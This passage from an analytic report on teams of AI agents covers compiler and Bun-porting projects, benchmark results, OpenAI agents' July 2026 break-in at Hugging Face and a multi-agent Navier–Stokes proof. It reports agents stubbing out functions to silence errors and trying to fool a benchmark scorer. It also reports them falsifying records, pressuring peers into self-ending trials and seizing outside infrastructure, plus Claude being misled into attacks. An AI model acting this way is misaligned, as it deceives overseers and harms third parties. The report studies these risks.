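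The team had no orchestrator. Each agent worked in a loop of sessions, each starting in a fresh workspace with no memory of earlier ones. In each session, the agent read the notes in the shared repository, picked a task, did it and merged the result. To claim a task, an agent added a small text file named after it to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the second to choose another. The agents' changes still conflicted often, but the agents could usually resolve the conflicts themselves.

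At first there were hundreds of separate failing tests, so each agent could work on a different one. Once nearly all the tests passed, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. Then they tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one.

The agents made progress again after Carlini introduced a test that used GCC, a long-established C compiler. The test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection of the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed to run, the fault was in the files compiled by Claude's compiler. Suppose that compiler mishandles 20 of 1,000 files. A build that uses it for the whole kernel fails. But an agent that uses it for 50 random files will get one mishandled file on average, usually a different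 one from the other agents'.

Carlini put most of his own effort into tests like this. He kept their output short because long output fills an agent's context. He also added an option to run only a small sample of the tests, because agents would otherwise spend hours on testing. When new features began to break old ones, he added automatic checks to block such changes.

The project still reached a limit, as fixes kept breaking other things. Carlini tried hard to remove several faults but did not fully succeed. One fault affects the 16-bit mode in which Linux starts on PC processors. Linux allows 32 kilobytes of code for this stage, but the agents' compiler produced over 60, so it relies on GCC for that step. The agents' compiler also produces less efficient code than GCC does with all optimisation switched off. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created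 the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

Carlini had given earlier models the same project. Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. A better model may therefore explain much of the progress, though he doesn't report whether the earlier attempts used teams.

### Half a million lines of Bun

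*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a larger job with closer supervision. Bun, which Sumner created and Anthropic bought in 2025, runs JavaScript programs. It had 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig, and bugs in how it handled memory kept causing crashes. The Rust compiler catches many such bugs, so Sumner had agents translate the whole program into Rust. The agents ran on a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 and finished in 11 days in May 2026, at a cost of about $165,000.

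Sumner ran about 50 workflows, which are scripts that start agents and pass work between them. Typically, one agent translated a file, two others looked for faults in the translation, and a fourth fixed them. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught bugs that the compiler had accepted, including one that would have freed the same memory twice. Copies of one model tend to share blind spots, but these reviewers evidently didn't share all of the translator's.

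Before the agents started translating, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. He then tried the workflow on three of the 1,448 files. Two minutes into the full run, the agents were interfering with each other. One set aside the unfinished changes in the shared folder, another restored them, and then a reset command discarded uncommitted work. Giving every agent its own folder would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned these commands and later split the agents into four groups of 16, with one folder for each group.

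None of the first full translation worked. The Rust compiler listed about 16,000 errors, and a workflow divided them among the 64 agents. Some agents removed errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem went away within hours.

After that, the agents worked on fixing failures in Bun's own test suite. The suite is written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version without being changed. It has about 60,000 tests, with over a million individual checks. In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

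For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched the workflows, read their output and, when something went wrong, changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. He estimates that the port would have taken three engineers who knew the program well about a year. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the port since June, and Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in the copy on his computer.

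### Teams on ProgramBench

Neither account compares the team with a single agent. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks. In each task, agents get a program they can run but not read, along with its documentation, and have to write a new program that behaves identically. Hidden tests score the result from 0 to 1.

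In the main experiments, an orchestrator could start up to five other agents, all copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some runs added guidance, which told the agents to plan first, then write the code, then verify it. The table gives averages per task for single agents and for teams whose orchestrator waits for the others to report:

| Arrangement | Score | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.52 | $0.24 | 1.9 minutes |
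| One agent with guidance | 0.58 | $0.38 | 2.5 minutes |
| Team | 0.62 | $1.28 | 6.5 minutes |
| Team with guidance, helpers at every stage | 0.63 | $2.29 | 9.5 minutes |
| Team with guidance, helpers for planning only | 0.63 | $1.12 | 4.7 minutes |

The teams scored higher than single agents, both with guidance and without it, but they cost three to six times as much and took longer. They were slower because they did much more work. An unguided team made about 96 tool calls per task, compared with 19 for an unguided single agent.

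Guiding the single agent closed more than half of the gap between its score and the unguided team's, for 14 cents. Guiding the team added about 0.01 to its score and a dollar to its cost. Guidance mattered more when the orchestrator kept working while the other agents did. Without guidance, such an orchestrator often acted on partial results or finished before the other agents had, and its team scored 0.56, less than one guided agent.

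Planning was the best use of extra agents because, on this benchmark, planning means running the original program to discover what it does. As with the finance questions of Kim and colleagues, each agent can find facts that the others lack. Samway and colleagues tested larger teams with a cheaper model related to Sol in the supporting roles. When they increased the number of planning agents from two to 16, runs of the original program rose from 15 to 109 and the score rose by 2.2 points. For agents that wrote or checked code, the score stopped rising at four agents.

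The paper doesn't test how well independent attempts would score for the same money as a team, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Two runs of a guided agent on the same task differed in score by 0.066 on average. If the agent's scores follow a bell curve, the best of six attempts should average about 0.65. Six attempts cost $2.28, about as much as the guided team that scored 0.63. The best of three should average about 0.63, which matches the planning team's score at about the same cost. Someone would have to pick the best attempt without seeing the hidden tests, but agents could compare each attempt with the original program.

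The teams' gains were generally largest on easy tasks. In these tests, extra agents mostly improved programs that one agent could already write fairly well, so the results only weakly support the idea that a team can do what one agent can't. Some models also made little or no use of a team. Claude Opus 4.7 almost never gave work to other agents when it orchestrated without guidance, and it gained nothing.

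### A faster route to the same score

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026), Anthropic reports a different result on 166 of the ProgramBench tasks. A team of three agents reached a score of 0.6 about 1.8 times as fast as a single agent. But the scores then levelled off and converged, so the team finished no better, and it used more tokens. Anthropic estimated the times by dividing each agent's token counts by fixed processing speeds and adding the measured time for tools, so real waiting times could differ.

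The two results may differ because the single agents did different amounts of work. *Agensh* (2026) gives ProgramBench's time budget as six hours per task, but Samway and colleagues' single agents stopped after two or three minutes. Either a team or a paragraph of guidance got more work out of the model. Anthropic set its agents to maximum effort and followed them until their scores had nearly stopped rising, and by then the team's advantage had disappeared. The models and the teams also differed, so this explanation is only plausible.

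The same card also reports results on BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark where the work is easier to split. A team of five agents with a combined limit of five million tokens scored 85.4%, and a single agent with a limit of ten million scored 84.3%. That difference is small enough to be chance, but the team took a fifth of the time. It was no faster on the easiest questions and typically about three times as fast on the hardest.

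### One agent with the same budget

To find out what the team added to the C compiler, Carlini would have had to run one agent through the same 2,000 sessions one after another, which would take 32 weeks if each session took as long as the team's did. There is some reason to expect that this would produce a similar compiler. Every session in the team started without memory and relied on the code and notes in the repository. A lone agent's sessions would have had those too, with no conflicting changes to resolve.

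But the lone agent might also have got stuck, as single agents did in the game LP85 even with five times the usual budget. A fresh session can drop a bad idea from the last one, unless the idea is in the notes. A single unbroken session would probably have failed much earlier, because its context would have filled up. So a single-copy test that ends with the first session doesn't show what agents working one at a time could do with 2,000 sessions and a place to keep notes.

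The missing comparison matters less for Bun, because speed made the project possible even if one agent could have done every part of it. If all 64 agents worked throughout the 11 days, one agent would need 704 days for the same work. Sumner couldn't accept even one year without new features and bug fixes, and says the realistic alternative was not to port Bun at all.

### Why the checks mattered so much

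The Linux kernel case is the closest thing to a controlled experiment in either project. The 16 agents were doing the work of one until Carlini changed the test, which let them fix different bugs in parallel. The model and the number of agents stayed the same. The test had to detect success and also give each agent a different fault to work on, which a single pass or fail for the whole kernel couldn't do. In the Bun port, the 16,000 compiler errors gave the agents separate faults to work on.

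A team also works towards whatever the check measures, so faults that the check misses can remain. The empty functions in Bun, for example, satisfied the compiler. In another case, an agent set a limit to a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048, and left a comment saying a later stage would correct it, but none did. Two reviewers and more than a million checks missed the mistake. It cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. Sumner lists 19 known regressions of various kinds, all since fixed.

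Good checks also took a lot of human work. Bun's tests and GCC existed before the agents started, and Carlini and Sumner are experts who kept adjusting the harness. These projects therefore show what many copies can do with skilled help, which a well-funded group might have but a novice attacker would not. If a team of agents stalls on a dangerous task in a safety test, the cause may lie as much in the test harness as in the model. For example, the 16 agents stuck on the kernel would have looked incapable if no one had given them a way to test a few files at a time.

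## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. Carlini and Sumner had given their coding agents shared folders, rules for dividing the work and tests to measure progress. The OpenAI agents worked out similar arrangements for themselves, although OpenAI had meant to keep each one isolated.

Two reports from August 2026 describe what happened. Wijk and colleagues investigated for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They studied the agents' messages and reasoning from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's *Incident Technical Report* covers a longer period and describes how the company had trained the models.

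### A test with impossible tasks

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a flag. OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own workspace. Their budgets varied, and some could run for days.

Some of the tasks are probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. Agents with an impossible task kept looking for another way to pass. Some noticed that they could leave messages on the internal service they shared with other agents for downloading software.

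| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 23:00 | An agent with an impossible task sets up the main message board. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages. |
| 10 July, 09:40 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posts them to the board. |
| 11 July, 04:40 | The same agent gets a Hugging Face server to disclose private data. |
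| 11 July, 16:00 | Another agent runs its own commands on Hugging Face's systems. |
| 12 July, 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop at the same moment. The investigators don't know why. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the agents that are still running. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved. |

About 1,200 agents used the board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. The attacking agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

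About 95% of the attacking agents were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. OpenAI describes the two models as similar in scale.

### A check that didn't exist

Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task, and submitting it would have been enough to pass. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but much of the group's work over the next days was an attempt to fool one.

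The agent that had founded the board spread this mistake when it told a newcomer that the scorer was strict. The agents also couldn't easily discover the error through experience, because an agent stops running when it submits its answer. An agent that submitted the calculated flag and passed couldn't have told the others.

Accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers to the benchmark in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's report also says they were looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most agents wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts, with the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and solutions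 for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely. Most agents seem to have had both motives, so the accounts conflict less than they first appear to.

The attack failed by the agents' own measure, because they found nothing at Hugging Face that helped them fool the scorer. But it damaged Hugging Face's security, which a benchmark score would not have shown.

### An organisation nobody set up

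About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder gave it a file of notes, and the new agent took over the research. It wrote in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and divided the work into three approaches: replacing the target program with an easier one, altering the records of what agents had done, and interfering with the grading.

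This agent became a coordinator simply because others accepted its assignments. It sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, which often delegated parts to others. Wijk and colleagues traced 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that originated with the coordinator. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be from about 15% to 50%.

But the coordinator never controlled the group. Its share of all assignments fell from about 20% on 9 July to 5% on 11 July, when other agents took the lead in organising the attack on Hugging Face. Only 25 of the 100 agents whose motives the investigators classified joined because of an assignment or a division of labour. Messages that shared information or ideas outnumbered those classed as coordination by almost ten to one, although some assignments may have been put in another category. In this respect the group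 resembled the forum in Anthropic's vulnerability search more than an orchestrator directing workers.

The agents also developed rules for shared resources. One agent could own a file or a project. Others could call "HOLD" to make everyone wait, or "VETO" to block a proposal. In one team, only the owner could change a certain file. When the file disappeared and the owner didn't respond, a teammate with a backup hesitated to break the rule. It announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

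These rules often failed:

- An agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Nobody replied in time, so it went ahead.
- Another agent found that somebody had overwritten shared code despite its call to hold.
- On 13 July, an agent posted under another's name by accident and triggered an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signature without checking it.
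- Agents overinterpreted small amounts of data. One predicted when a wave of machine restarts would come and persuaded others to hurry their plans. The restarts came much later.

Good ideas didn't always spread, either. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes to keep messages from getting lost on the crowded board. No agent ever wrote to the first mailbox, and the second caught on only after other agents copied it.

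### Trials that ended an agent's own run

The agents could learn some things only through what Wijk and colleagues call self-risking experiments. To see the scorer at work, an agent had to submit an answer, which ended its run. To find out whether an easier target would replace the original, an agent had to disable the original, which it probably couldn't recover.

Agents were useful for this if they had little to lose, either because they had little budget left or because they had already seen the calculated flag and believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents that were nearly out of budget and persuade them to volunteer. Some recruiters applied pressure. One volunteer had to agree to "permadeath". When another was reluctant to give up its remaining budget, a recruiter told it that its own score was already lost while the result could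 save hundreds.

The trade made sense for the group. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of still passing its task. A trial would end its run, but the result would raise the chances of 1,000 other agents by 0.1 percentage points each. The group would lose 0.01 expected passes and gain one. A lone agent would lose the same 0.01 and gain nothing.

The longest series of trials concerned the scorer. On 9 July, several agents that were about to finish arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after they had stopped. Their reports showed that the idea worked but revealed little else. The coordinator later began working on the project, and its recruiters found more volunteers, but none of the attempts on 10 July seem to have succeeded. Early on 11 July, one volunteer, with technical help from at least half a dozen agents, revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer.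 Later agents used this to target their own trials more precisely. The agent that had first proposed the idea decided not to try an ambitious version on itself because it thought the risk to its own task was too high.

The group could learn from a test even when the agent running it never reported back. On 9 July, one agent urged another, which had little budget left, to test a way of restarting its machine. The second agent announced the test, and the others never heard from it again. Within about ten minutes, others had concluded that the method was fatal and warned everyone not to repeat it.

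As a simplified example, suppose a task has five steps. At each step, ten methods look equally good, but only one works, and trying any of the other nine ends an agent's run.

- A lone agent has a 10% chance at each step, so it finishes 0.001% of the time. A larger budget doesn't help, because its first wrong choice is its last.
- If 1,000 independent copies try, the chance that at least one finishes is about 1%.
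- A team of 1,000 that tests methods one at a time and shares the results loses at most nine agents per step. At least 955 agents finish.

If single copies ran one after another, each with the notes of those before it, they would need at most 46 runs. A lone agent has no later copy to continue its work, and neither does an agent in a test that starts each attempt in a fresh workspace with no notes.

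The example assumes that trials give clear results and that one of the methods works, but in the incident the results were often unclear. The investigators never saw an agent succeed in replacing its target or in deliberately restarting its machine, and they can't say whether the plan for replacing targets could have worked.

### Could one agent have done it?

Wijk and colleagues state their main claim about the group more strongly in their summary than in the body of their report. The summary says that the agents reached milestones "they could not have achieved working on their own". The body says that even very long-lived agents of similar ability "likely" could not have reached them. A footnote adds that the difficulty of some milestones is hard to judge without more experiments, that the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, and that some of the coordination may have distracted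 them from their goals.

Running the same model with the same tasks and budgets but no message board could settle this, but nobody did. The investigators couldn't, because OpenAI had locked the research model away after the incident. Many of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched never used the board, and they might serve as a rough comparison. But the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators came from searches for use of the board or signs of the intrusion, so the report doesn't cover what the other agents did. The board's users also differed from the rest. They were more likely to have impossible tasks, and OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join.

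There is good evidence that single agents could do some of the important steps. One agent found the Hugging Face credentials and, 19 hours later, the first way to extract private data. OpenAI attributes the main chain of the compromise to one instance of the research model, though the investigators' account divides it between at least two agents. In May, during training, an agent had used an exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file it needed. At least three agents also seem to have found ways to falsify the record of their own actions before another agent published the method that spread, although errors in the reconstructed times could explain this apparent order.

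Other steps depended on the group. The agent that founded the board thought of looking for Hugging Face credentials on 9 July, but a different agent took up the search and found them the next day. Once an agent had published a way in, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and worked on separate parts of the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, so a slower attacker might not have got as far.

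A lone agent might also have stayed unnoticed for longer. On 4 July, before the ExploitGym runs that led to the attack, heavy traffic from earlier agents crashed the service they used for messages. OpenAI investigated and replaced the service, which erased the agents' earlier message board.

The claim is therefore strongest for trials whose results reach the board only after the agent that ran them has stopped, because a lone agent can't use those results. It is plausible for how much access the agents gained before Hugging Face responded. It is weak for the break-in itself, because one or two agents made the main discoveries. Those agents might have succeeded without the board, or they might have needed the leads and tools that others posted there.

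### How much the investigators could see

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read and summarise most of them. The agents made mistakes. For example, one reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts.

Wijk and colleagues warn that the analysis agents tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they read about, and so may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the activity was. That bias would favour the claim that the group could do what one agent couldn't. Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, and the investigators can't rule out that it misled them on purpose.

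The counts of messages and participants are more reliable than the accounts of teamwork. The investigators took 100 random messages from the board and could trace nearly all of them to agents in their transcripts. But the figure of 700 attackers depends on an AI model's judgement of who took part.

Some press accounts overstate the evidence. CBS News, in *What is an "AI swarm"?*, says that all 1,200 agents carried out the hack and hid their tracks from human researchers. The investigators found about 700 attackers. At least 96 agents falsified some record of their actions, but these falsifications were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. Agents rarely reasoned about how to avoid detection by people.

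### What training to collaborate may have contributed

In Anthropic's experiments, agents often had trouble working together as peers. The agents in the July attack had unusual preparation for this, because OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and for collaboration between agents. In this kind of training, a model gets an official tool for starting a few helper agents, giving them work and exchanging information with them.

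OpenAI thinks this training had a side effect. In rare cases, agents in training began to communicate through improvised channels even when they didn't have the official tool. One agent might save a note for itself in a shared place, and another would find it and infer that other agents were present. By mid-May, agents in training were using the internal download service as a message board. When communicating this way helped them complete a task, the training process rewarded the behavior, making it more likely to happen again.

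A later review of one training run supports part of this explanation. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply, which fits the idea that the model learned to use such channels better. The review doesn't show that collaboration training caused this, because OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained without it. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also joined the board, but Sol doesn't provide that comparison because OpenAI trains its other leading models to collaborate too. An OpenAI researcher gave the investigators a similar explanation, but the question was outside their remit.

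Persistence probably mattered as much. An agent that gives up on an impossible task has no reason to look for other agents. When OpenAI tested agents on ExploitGym with the instructions and software from its commercial products added, attacks on outside systems became over 100 times rarer. So the incident depended on the agents' inclinations as well as their abilities. But someone else could remove those instructions, so an inability argument can't rely on them.

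### GTG-1002, a campaign that people directed

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an earlier case in which attackers ran many copies of a model on purpose. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group succeeded against a few of them.

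The operators built a harness around Claude Code in which some copies of Claude coordinated the work and others did the technical tasks. They told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security company. The copies could examine several targets in parallel, look for weaknesses, test stolen credentials and sort through the data they found. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

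People made the main decisions. They chose the targets and intervened at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. For example, they approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen credentials, and decided which data to take. They also had to check results, because Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented findings.

In the July attack, agents chose Hugging Face as a target, published the credentials for others to use and decided among themselves how far to go. They also checked each other's results by reproducing them. When one agent posted a way to extract data from Hugging Face, another repeated it before hundreds joined in.

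The GTG-1002 copies did much of their parallel work on separate targets, and the amount of such work can grow with the number of copies. This mainly adds speed and reach, and Anthropic's account doesn't show whether one copy given more time would have broken into the same organisations. But human operators can also provide the successor that a lone agent lacks. If a copy crashes during a risky trial, they can read its logs and start another with the result in its instructions. They don't need a copy that will give up its own task, or a message board for recruiting one.

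## Ten thousand agents on a mathematics problem

Two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that a much larger group, which it had set up on purpose, had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations. These equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For a fluid of constant density, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν (nu) is the viscosity, which tends to smooth the motion, and f is an outside force, such as stirring. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a motion that starts smooth can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars.

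The official problem can be solved by proving any one of four statements. Statements A and B say that no singularity forms without an outside force. C and D say that one can form under some smooth force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims a proof of C and D. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up without limit, while its total energy stays finite. An infinite force could do this trivially. The hard part is making the other terms of the equation grow without limit while cancelling each other so precisely that the force stays smooth.

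The proof doesn't settle A or B, the versions without a force. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) point out in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that most people mean this version when they speak of the Navier–Stokes problem.

### How OpenAI organised the agents

On 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, OpenAI began running groups of agents on all the open ones and on a few easier problems. The agents used an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. Some groups worked on A and B, and others on C and D.

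One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and, to OpenAI's surprise, proved that a singularity can form even without an outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and switched them to a further-trained version of the model. Later, it used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received some of these ideas. It had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started.

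The Navier–Stokes work took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. If 10,000 agents wrote all of it, each wrote an average of 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. We don't know how much those messages helped. OpenAI's announcement does not describe how the agents divided the work within a group, and *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) notes that the mathematical papers describe no method. Xu Chao writes on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, in a summary of an interview with OpenAI's Noam Brown, that agents can on their own divide up work, form a hierarchy and review each other's work.

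### Have mathematicians verified it?

After the agents finished, GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours translating the result into Lean and checking it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. On 11 September the Clay Institute said that the problem "has apparently been settled", but that it would deliberately take its time over its own evaluation. People still have to confirm that the statement checked in Lean is the real problem, because Lean can't check that.

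The 166-page written proof is less certain. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared it with the Lean code in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that the two use different arguments in places. For example, one estimate in the written proof requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five and is therefore weaker. The Lean proof could therefore be right even if the written one contains a mistake, though Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that it does. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. At the end of October, mathematicians were still trying to follow the written argument.

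The Lean check covers what Astra wrote in the last 17 hours, which may differ slightly from what the 10,000 agents wrote in the first 88. If Astra repaired a gap, the agents' own proof was incomplete.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result, a singularity without any outside force. Shortly afterwards, *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* in Hindustan Times reported that nobody outside their team had checked it. According to *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* in the same newspaper, the proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released.

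### Ten percent of the credit

Brown discussed the proof in Patel's interview *Noam Brown* (2026). Understanding AI quotes him as saying, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent". He credited mostly the strength of the model. He also said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, and that he had no evidence the problem needed 10,000. OpenAI hadn't run the comparison because of the cost.

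Brown is playing down his own field here, which makes the remark more believable, though OpenAI also gains if people think its new model is very strong. But a percentage of credit is hard to interpret when a result needs two things at once. Suppose the chances of finding the proof were as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | One agent | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0% | 1% |
| New model | 2% | 60% |

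Switching to the new model adds 59 percentage points with 10,000 agents, and going from one agent to 10,000 adds 58 points with the new model, so either change seems to account for nearly all of the improvement. Brown could therefore be right about the model even if a single copy would almost always have failed. The inability argument depends on the bottom row, because a tester and an attacker use the same model. Brown's guess about 1,000 agents doesn't fill in that row either, since 1,000 is still a large group.

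Several other things may have contributed:

- People chose the problem, noticed that the Euler solution might help, and moved ideas between groups.
- The agents could build on published work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing a way to construct singularities with an outside force.
- The rumours encouraged OpenAI to try. They turned out to concern Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had found singularities in related equations. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* reports that both teams took the same broad approach, which Buckmaster says almost nobody else was working on. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to train its models.

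Two experts, Alpöge and Buckmaster, got close to the result after about a year of work with Claude and Codex, without OpenAI's 10,000 agents. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe another large result from a much smaller group of agents. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased Claude model, coordinating about 60 agents, had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for about 42% of the zeros, and Claude raised that to more than 66%. It wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics, about as much as two or three of the Navier–Stokes agents wrote on average. The problems are too different to compare directly, but this is some evidence that a strong model doesn't need thousands of copies to produce important mathematics.

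There is also weak evidence on the other side. According to Xu, Brown had expected from past trends that a Millennium problem would be solved in about 2028. The model may have beaten the trend on its own, or the large number of agents may explain part of the difference.

### What one agent would have to show

If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they worked for 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years. One agent might need much less, because a team wastes effort. Ord's range for λ gives a rough idea of how long smaller teams would take:

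| Agents | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 (no waste) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88 hours | 88 hours | 88 hours |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 18 days | 37 days |
| 100 | 37 days | 92 days | 1 year |
| 1 | 1 year | 6 years | 100 years |

The more effort the team wasted, the sooner a single agent would catch up, because it would have less useful work to redo. But Ord made his estimate for a different model, and the table holds only if a single agent would eventually finish, which is the point in doubt.

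A proper comparison would use the same version of the model, with the same tools and hints, in at least three other arrangements:

1. 10,000 independent copies, with 13 million tokens each. If one of them found a proof, the group didn't need to communicate, although it may still have needed the numbers. If all of them failed, we could be 95% confident that a single copy with that budget has less than a 0.03% chance.
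2. One agent with 130 billion tokens, working in successive sessions and keeping notes. This would show whether the team added anything besides speed, as one did on the game LP85.
3. A team of 1,000 for the same 88 hours. This would test Brown's guess at about a tenth of the cost.

One run each of the team and the single agent wouldn't be enough to show a difference between them. A team that succeeds on its only attempt could have a true chance of success as low as 5%, so the single agent's failure might not reflect any real difference. Even if the team succeeded every time and the single agent failed every time, it would take four runs of each for the probability of getting that result by chance to fall to about 3%.

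Eight runs could cost a customer tens of millions of dollars, judging by estimates of what one run cost. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate that a customer would have paid between several million and about ten million dollars, and that OpenAI's own computing cost was nearer one million.

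A test on the Euler problem would take much less compute. A hundred agents working for 50 hours is 5,000 agent-hours, less than 1% of the Navier–Stokes total, so eight such runs would take about 5% as many agent-hours as the Navier–Stokes run. A single agent would need at most seven months to do the same work as one run. The proof is now public, so the test would need the model as it was before 8 September and a copy of the internet from before that date.

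### Two budgets for the same problems

A larger budget can change a test result even without 10,000 agents. Suppose a tester gives a model 68 open mathematics problems, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours on each (these numbers are invented too), and the model solves two. The tester then keeps trying until all the attempts have cost $220,000 in total, by which point the model has solved five.

So the model could solve at least three of the 66 problems it failed to solve in the first run. The first run cost at most $20,400, or $10,200 for each problem solved, while the other three solutions cost at least $66,000 each. The first run alone gave little reason to expect these three solutions.

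The total cost is about 11 times the first run's maximum possible cost. If the model had the same chance of solving every problem, 11 attempts at each should have solved about 19, so solving only five would suggest that it can solve just a few of the problems, even with repeated attempts.

The two totals wouldn't show whether cooperation helped. The three extra solutions could have come from more independent attempts, longer attempts, better instructions or agents exchanging results. The larger total also includes every attempt, so the number of solved problems could not have fallen. To isolate cooperation, the tester could spend about $3,200 on each problem in each of three ways: 11 independent agents, one agent with the whole budget, and a team of 11 that shares its progress. Each arrangement would cost about $220,000. With so few problems solved, a difference of two or three solutions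 between arrangements would still be weak evidence.

The first run's two limits, $300 and 72 hours, also affect teams differently. If a single agent stops because it has spent $300, a team under the same limit would only divide that money among its members. But if the agent runs out of time with money left, a team could use the rest within the 72 hours. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes group would have exceeded both limits, since it had spent far more than $300 by hour 72 and took another 16 hours to find the proof.

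## Many copies doing AI research

At any moment in August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, three times as many as OpenAI ran on the Navier–Stokes problem. If copies of a model speed up the building of its successor, they affect much more than one task. But unlike a mathematical proof, AI research often cannot be checked automatically and depends on experiments that need the same scarce chips as the agents.

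### What the developers measured

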